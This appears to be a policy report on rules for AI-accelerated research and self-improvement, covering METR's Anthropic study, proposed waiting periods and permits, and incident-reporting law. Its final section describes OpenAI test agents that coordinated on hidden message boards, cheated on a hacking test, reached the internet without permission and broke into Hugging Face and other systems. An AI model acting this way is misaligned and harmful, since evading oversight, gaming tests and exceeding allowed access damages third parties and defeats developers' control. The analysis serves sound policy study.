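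The framework that a large developer must publish goes further, because it must cover models used "extensively internally" and the company must follow it. This amounts to a duty to assess, although the company chooses the method.

SB 53 also creates a duty to report. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. No other American rule in force gives officials regular information about models that the public never sees. But the duty has weak points:

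- The company reports on "any assessment", so the summary can only be as good as the assessment its own framework calls for.
- The subject is catastrophic risk, so the company need not report how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving.
- The summaries are confidential, and outside researchers cannot compare them with what the company tells the public.

Defenders of the design can argue that confidentiality makes companies more candid, and that a state emergency office needs to know about disasters more than about research methods. This argument is reasonable if the office has staff who can tell a careful summary from an empty one.

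New York and Illinois will require frameworks on much the same subjects. Large developers must submit New York's disclosure statement even if they never release their models, but the statement contains nothing about what the models do.

### From a distant danger to a present trend in China

TC260 has described the risks it warns about as nearer with each version of its Framework. In 2024 the committee treated AI that copies itself and seeks power as a future possibility. The 2025 version still described a sudden, unexpected leap in ability as only a possibility.

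In the preface to the 2026 version, TC260 says that AI "already" shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This goes further than Anthropic, which says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, though the two may mean different things by the term. TC260 seems to use it in something like OpenAI's looser sense.

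The sentence is only a warning. It gives nobody a task, and the Framework is a recommendation in any case. The same document has a more practical entry on AI-made training data. TC260 warns that if developers mix synthetic data into training without screening it, errors and biases build up and the model may get worse. This is a known problem with letting models teach their successors, but it is nearly the opposite of the problem in the preface, which is models improving too fast.

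### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer with revenue of several billion dollars sells ordinary models and keeps its best one, trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations, for its own staff. This model leads a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, about the share that Anthropic reported for Claude in August 2026.

In the EU, the compute figure is far above 10^25, so the Act would presume systemic risk if it applies, but whether it does is a difficult question. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The company can argue that its model fits this exclusion and will continue to. The Commission could answer that the legislators meant to exclude models that are being researched, whereas this one is used to do the research.

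Recital 97 includes an exception for a company's own model when it is used in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others. A model that designs the company's next commercial product looks fairly essential to providing it. The legislators then wrote that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This is the Commission's strongest textual support, but a recital cannot override an article. The articles place their duties on "providers", who put something on the market or into service. Putting a system into service includes a company's own use "in the Union", so daily use of the model by staff in Paris might bring it under the Act, while the same use in San Francisco might not.

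The answer is clearer if the company also sells a version of the model. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so the developer would have the same duties for an internal version as for the one it sells. If the internal model helps to build a successor that the company sells, the company must also assess that successor for loss of control. METR's template suggests checking whether an earlier model has left hidden faults in its successor. However, this assessment comes after the internal model has already helped to build the successor.

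California's law applies more clearly to this case. The model exceeds the compute threshold and the company exceeds the revenue threshold, and neither threshold requires the company to sell the model. The company has to assess the model under its own framework before using it extensively, and send summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released the model.

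A Chinese developer in the same position has no binding duty. The CAC's 2023 measures exempt organisations that do not offer their technology to the public, and the planned standard for agents may not apply to a model that is not for sale. DeepSeek's new policy would not change much, because its strictest level requires the company to keep the weights private, and the weights of a model doing internal research would be private anyway.

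| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company assess the model? | Who learns of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding; Code for signatories | Yes, if the Act covers models used only internally, which is unclear | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Yes, by the method in its own framework | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Yes, by its own framework | State office learns who the developer is, not what the model does |
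| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and audits binding from 2028 | Yes, by its own framework | Outside auditor, then the public in redacted form |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Only for hacking ability, and only if the company takes part | Federal testers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The signatories promise to monitor capabilities in training | Outside auditor and a board committee |
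| China's 2023 measures | Binding | No | Nobody |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Recommended | Only as general advice | Nobody |

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The case is close to reality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest outside account of how much AI is speeding up a leading developer's research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

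They interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staff numbers, surveys, forecasts for future models and benchmark scores of unreleased Anthropic models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR's researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

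Measuring a faster rate does not show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, because other causes account for a fifth of the 0.9 rise.

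The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows why. People may overrate the help they get, or they may finish many more tasks, only some of which make the next model better.

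Employees told METR that the gains came mostly from AI assisting human researchers, not from AI working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

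### Doubts about the figure

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from underestimating Anthropic's earlier progress.

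Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. This is perhaps the study's most practical finding for governments, because officials would have seen the acceleration late under a rule that takes effect when a company releases a model.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts that the study is good evidence of "weak recursion", in which a technology helps to make better versions of itself, as railways did by carrying the materials for more railways. "Strong recursion", in which a system plans and builds its successor by itself, would be new, and the author sees almost no evidence of it. He suspects that people usually specify the "well-specified tasks". He also notes that METR ruled out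 training compute but not the much larger amounts of computing power that laboratories now use to run models, including AI research assistants.

The last point is fair but does not really contradict METR. If Anthropic sped up by paying to run many more agents, AI still caused the acceleration, though money would limit how long it could last. The distinction between weak and strong recursion is more useful for lawmakers, since a rule aimed at systems that build their successors without human help would not cover anything METR saw.

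Mowshowitz draws a much darker conclusion, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that a trend from one year of data at one company will continue without slowing, which METR did not claim.

Outsiders can't resolve these disagreements, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had occurred, but it wrote that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap"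 and so add to the danger. He may well be right about the methods, but that is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator that could keep it secret, and no American regulator had a right to ask for the evidence.

### A threshold in a share-sale filing

Anthropic's own disclosure came five days later. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of one paragraph in it:

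- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy.
- On 10 November it stated that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

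Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the threshold, which can be reached in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not claim to have. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline pace. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

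A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The card states that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It makes sense for a warning threshold to include expectations, because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's study included its forecasts for future models.

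Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by both staff and models, and carry out more security research and alignment tests. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first version of the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed.

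The company's earlier public statement had been more reassuring than its private one. The public version of its August risk report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2, although it considered its central estimate, just below 2, more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

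### Who had to publish what

No framework in Europe, America or China required METR's study or its publication. Anthropic invited METR, chose what to show and decided what to remove. The EU's Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, but their findings go to the AI Office and cover that model, not the pace of the company's research. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would examine acceleration only if the company had made a commitment about it in its own framework.

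California's SB 53 came closest to covering the August statement, because it bans materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But the sentence Brinsa criticises was about speed, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so a prosecutor would have had little basis for a case.

The company did have to disclose its risks in the filing. The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed to protect people who buy shares, requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers about material risks, and Anthropic evidently judged that the acceleration was one. Once its shares trade, it will also have to update investors in regular reports. A developer that stays private has no such duty and could cross the same threshold without telling any American authority, unless it also foresaw a catastrophe as California defines one.

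## Proposals to limit self-improvement by law

Securities law led Anthropic to tell investors that AI was speeding up its research, but no law limits how fast that research can go. People who want a limit have proposed four kinds: tests that a model must pass before it helps build its successor, a mandatory waiting period, permits that become stricter as AI does more of the research, and a pause or ban. None of these had become law by early December 2026.

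One argument for controlling the research as well as the finished products concerns timing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with aircraft. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), a commentary from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, likens this to raising a dam as the water rises. The method works only if the water rises slowly enough for people to notice. Self-improving AI could bring dangers faster, and automation would leave fewer people in a position to see them. The author also doubted that companies would slow down without outside pressure, and in July no leading developer had done so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back training since then. OpenAI acted after one of its models got around safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human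 control?*

### Tests before a model helps to build the next

Developers mostly test models in preparation for release. This kind of rule would also require them to test a model before using it to develop its successor. Ben Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI regulation, finds the idea practical in principle. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough for the work. He doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be sufficient.

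Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the most complete proposal. Diario TI reports that developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk was unacceptable, regulators could block the model's training, internal use or release, so they could keep it out of a company's research even before release. Amodei had already called in June for compulsory tests that covered automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

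He would also let regulators pace development as a whole, which he prefers to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or deploying a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. The essay does not propose values for these thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a related idea the same day. They want society to limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before a system crosses each successive threshold.

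Another proposal would require a company to deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it in its own research. Lorica is less convinced by this, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The rule could also give a company a reason to release a model that is too dangerous for public use, because the company could not otherwise use it for research.

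In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports with independent audits, but he doesn't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily evade. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy of its own. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, raise a more basic objection, that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They say approving models one by one could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

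This objection is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against testing, because officials could still use a failed test as a reason to keep a model out of research.

### A compulsory waiting period

A waiting period can apply before anyone has decided that a model is safe. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Meanwhile, staff can use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and can abandon it.

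Amodei wants a law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. People could use the wait to study the new model before it influenced the next one. He compares the rule to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

To see how the rule is meant to work, suppose a company's AI takes 180 days to produce the next generation, and each generation after that takes half as long as the one before. The table adds a 60-day wait to every generation.

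| Generation | Days without a wait | Days with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 240 |
| 2 | 90 | 150 |
| 3 | 45 | 105 |
| 5 | 11 | 71 |
| 10 | 0.35 (about 8 hours) | 60 |
| All ten together | about 360 | about 960 |

Without a wait, *n* generations take 360 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) days in total, which is always less than 360. The 60-day wait adds 60*n* days, so the total keeps growing. It makes the first generation a third longer and the tenth about 170 times as long. Ten generations would take about 500 days with Anthropic's figure of 14 days, and about 1,260 days with a 90-day wait.

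Research times would not halve so neatly in practice, and the calculation assumes that no research happens during each wait. The company would continue its research with the previous model, which might be only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is only two or three times the length of a single wait, whereas the table counts ten waits. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the paper concludes that his proposal would not delay superintelligence that long. The paper's criticism of the simple calculation holds without the forecasting model, but its estimates of the delay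 depend on that model's assumptions.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short. He told TechCrunch that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but would let the industry come "dangerously close to the line". According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. The agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length, since an extension could give testers time to follow up a worrying result.

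The rule would also need careful drafting to avoid two loopholes. Safety research can make models more capable, so a company could do useful capabilities work under the exemption. And if the rule covered only models that were "much more capable" than the last, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps. A legislature could close the second loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the full waiting period.

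Separately from the waiting period, Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, while smaller research projects continued. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests how much ground the leading company could lose during a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days.

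### Permits that tighten with the degree of automation

The commentary in the Economic Observer, a newspaper, proposes a licensing system with five tiers. The proposal has no official status in China. The tiers resemble Epoch's scale of automation, but each has conditions attached.

| Tier | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research and development | Nothing extra |
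| 2 | Automatically optimises towards a fixed goal | Run the system in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions; submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Obtain a special permit; submit to continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully and recursively | No unsupervised development; any experiment needs the highest safeguards and a joint international evaluation |

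Business Standard reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 propose designs for quantum circuits, receive a score from an automatic evaluator and try again, with no human input between rounds. If a company used the same method to improve a training algorithm and people set the goal, the work would probably belong in tier 2. If the model also chose what to improve, the work would move to tier 3.

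The proposal would also place four "gates" between the stages of self-improvement. The first limits a model's permission to change itself or do original research, and the second controls its access to important resources. The third stops one system from carrying out every stage, so a model that designed a change could not also judge whether it worked. The fourth requires human approval for every major change. The developer would have to keep logs that nobody could alter, name the people responsible and carry liability insurance to match the tier.

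The third gate may be the most useful idea in the scheme, because a model that evaluates its successor can miss a fault they share. A second AI system built by the same company might also have that fault, so separating the stages would help most if people or an unrelated system did the evaluation.

Permits would let ordinary work continue while regulators concentrated on the riskiest projects. Regulators would have to decide whether to grade a whole company, a model or a single project. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so one company could have work in several tiers at once. The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 would also shift as people handed more decisions to AI, and companies would have a strong incentive to report that this had not happened.

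### A pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute wants restrictions without delay. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded on 28 September to the heads of government who had issued the Call for Control. He cited the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel supports this, and also wants governments to pay for technology that could verify a future agreement through the hardware AI runs on. The pressure on companies would not require a new statute and would have no fixed end date.

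SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two Anthropic staff members, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued in June for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of frontier models. But in November, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

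Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, a verified international agreement would be the natural goal; otherwise, his case rests on his confidence that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

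In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders argued that slowing development would not be enough. The pause would affect self-improvement sooner than the ban because it covers the work that could lead to such a system. To apply the ban, a court would need a way to measure whether a system had surpassed human ability, which is difficult when models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others.

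The planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would not slow anything down by itself, because its new provisions on recursive self-improvement concern audits and disclosure. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's position on regulation before harm occurs had changed in recent years, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026). As a test, Bullock suggested writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

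Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill addressing public anxiety about AI. A waiting period or compulsory testing would probably win more Republican votes than a ban, but any of the three would face a president who opposes limits on the pace of AI.

### What a law would count as self-improvement

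Lorica objects to a pause or ban mainly because nobody has defined what it would prohibit. He asks whether a company would break the law by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting an agent run experiments and choose the best results. He writes that he is not sure what a ban would cover without a clear and enforceable definition. Companies would also have little idea which of their ordinary tools were legal.

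Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, would draw the line between weak recursion, in which AI is an input to better AI, and strong recursion, in which a system builds its successor by itself. He supports laws worldwide against handing control of AI development to AI, and wants people to keep it "not just in name but in actual fact". But he opposes a ban on weak recursion, for three main reasons:

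- The same abilities that raise the risks also bring benefits. AI that is better at biology could help to develop medicines as well as weapons.
- AI that finds weaknesses in software is finding flaws that already existed, and that hostile states may already know about.
- Companies need capable AI to monitor their agents, protect their networks and study how models work. A broad ban would make this safety work much harder.

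Ball accepts that weak recursion could make frontier models far more capable within about a year and raise the risk of large-scale damage. In response, he favors outside evaluators working within the companies, publication of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits. His employer has an interest in the matter, but his argument against a broad ban is hard to dismiss. Taken literally, a ban on using AI to improve AI would cover practices that began years before anyone worried about losing control.

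His proposed line is harder to apply than it looks, because a company can move from weak to strong recursion without a clear break. The people in charge may approve every step while understanding fewer of them each month. A law against strong recursion would then apply only once human control had become nominal, and the people inside the company might be the last to recognise that it had. This supports the critics who want limits on the intermediate stages, even if a ban on all of them goes too far.

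Others have tried to make the line more precise. The Economic Observer author breaks full self-improvement into five steps. An AI system must:

1. identify its own weaknesses;
2. propose a new algorithm, structure or training method;
3. carry out the change and produce a new version;
4. judge independently whether the new version is better and whether it has new safety problems;
5. continue with the next round, relying less on people each time.

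By this test, no publicly known system had achieved full self-improvement by July. GPT-5.3-Codex had helped with its own training and deployment, but OpenAI's staff still controlled the training goals, basic architecture, computing power and final decisions. A regulator could use such a list to check each step separately and look for one that people still control.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started an initiative on the same problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model is more dangerous with write access to a company's training system than as an adviser in a chat window.

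Lawmakers could impose a waiting period without settling how to define recursive self-improvement. They would still have to define what counts as a much more capable model and as research that improves capabilities, but companies already have benchmark scores for the first and project records for the second. A waiting period would therefore be easier to write into law than a ban, though companies would still choose how to describe each project.

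### Large firms and foreign rivals

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents shape the law and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him alongside a social media user who thinks that Anthropic, having missed its own schedule, now wants the government to make competitors wait.

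Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which would spare most small firms. A newcomer that reached the frontier could still be at a disadvantage, depending on the type of rule. Permits, continuous audits and insurance cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they favour the largest companies. A waiting period costs little to administer. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's does, it would hold back the leader and give others time to catch up, including established companies that had fallen behind.

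Foreign competition is the more serious objection. An American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from using its own model in China. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese laboratories released the weights of new flagship models almost every month in 2026, and Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day wait that only Americans observed would use up a third to two thirds of that lead.

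Amodei would instead protect America's lead over China with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks it is larger than Amodei does. Their answer depends on these controls working, and the allegations against Megaspeed suggest that controls have been evaded before. Brakel's proposal to develop hardware verification addresses the problem more directly, since neither government is likely to accept a limit without a way to check that the other is complying. But the technology would take time to develop, and American companies would have to decide about their next models in the meantime.

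### The regulator's own mistakes

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down. An agency with that power could misjudge a model, give in to political pressure or favour a company whose staff it knew well. The concern has some basis in recent American practice, such as the Commerce Department's sudden order against Anthropic in June. CAISI, Amodei's example of a qualified agency, still has no statute to protect it.

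Amodei replies that officials should act only through clear procedures. The limits on emergency orders in the original FRONTIER Act offer one example. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so that a single weak federal agency would not decide for the whole country. The drawback is that a company could face several regulators who disagree about the same model.

The risk of official error also depends on the type of limit. A fixed waiting period needs the least judgement, because it starts automatically and ends on a known date unless an agency extends it. Tests and permits need far more. A company whose model is wrongly held back loses time and will complain at once, but if officials wrongly approve a model that hides faults in its successor, nobody may notice until the successor is already in use.

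## How the rules treat rogue agents

Limits on self-improvement are still proposals, but the EU and California already require companies to report certain incidents, and China is writing rules for agents. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for comparing these rules, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts. Legislators had mostly planned for a different kind of incident than this one, in which nobody died, no human ordered the attack, and it began inside a test, mostly with a model that OpenAI never released.

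### From a test to an attack

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. The company intended the agents to work separately, without internet access, on programs it gave them. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had already found ways to leave notes for one another on an internal server and to reach the internet. Agents in the July test did the same.

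The notes became a message board. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, found about 1,200 agents on the board from 7 to 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of a shared effort to cheat on the test. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

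Within hours the agents had a general method for producing correct answers without doing the work. They then inferred from a published paper that the automatic scorer would also check how they had reached the answers. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they reached the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

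The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

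| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff trace it to agents | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then rebuilds the server | Security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
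| 8 July | Agents create a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, then to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

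Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with the detection and says the company reported the attack to law enforcement. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attackers' 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves.

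OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Nobody outside the company has tested that statement thoroughly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

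### A German wiki and an Australian portal

In a separate case that spring, OpenAI agents took over a little-used German wiki for programmers and used it to exchange test answers and tips for getting round restrictions. They left about 18,000 messages, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Two outside researchers found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, as Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, but the company did not confirm the incident until 5 September. Two days later the European Commission said it had received a report but would not say when.

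TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated the wiki as misalignment and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The label matters because a company's security team usually has a fixed procedure for disclosing incidents outside the company, and its alignment researchers may not.

The OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian health data portal raises a different problem. Developers owe their duties under the AI Act and the American state laws to European or American authorities. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to warn another government that its agents have entered that government's systems, so the government must rely on the developer's goodwill or its own security staff to find out quickly.

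### Europe: which harm and which model

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague. Article 55 requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

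| What the model led to | First report due within | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Probably not. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
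| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Doubtful. Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were data and credentials |

In Europe, an event without death or injury can count as a reportable incident if it is a serious breach of computer security. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so under this rule its first report would have been due by 25 July. After the first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

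The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that a break-in is not a serious incident if it causes none of the harms in the Act's definition. The Commission could reply that data theft is harm to property, but it has not yet settled the point. Its detailed draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers only high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and expressly excludes general-purpose models.

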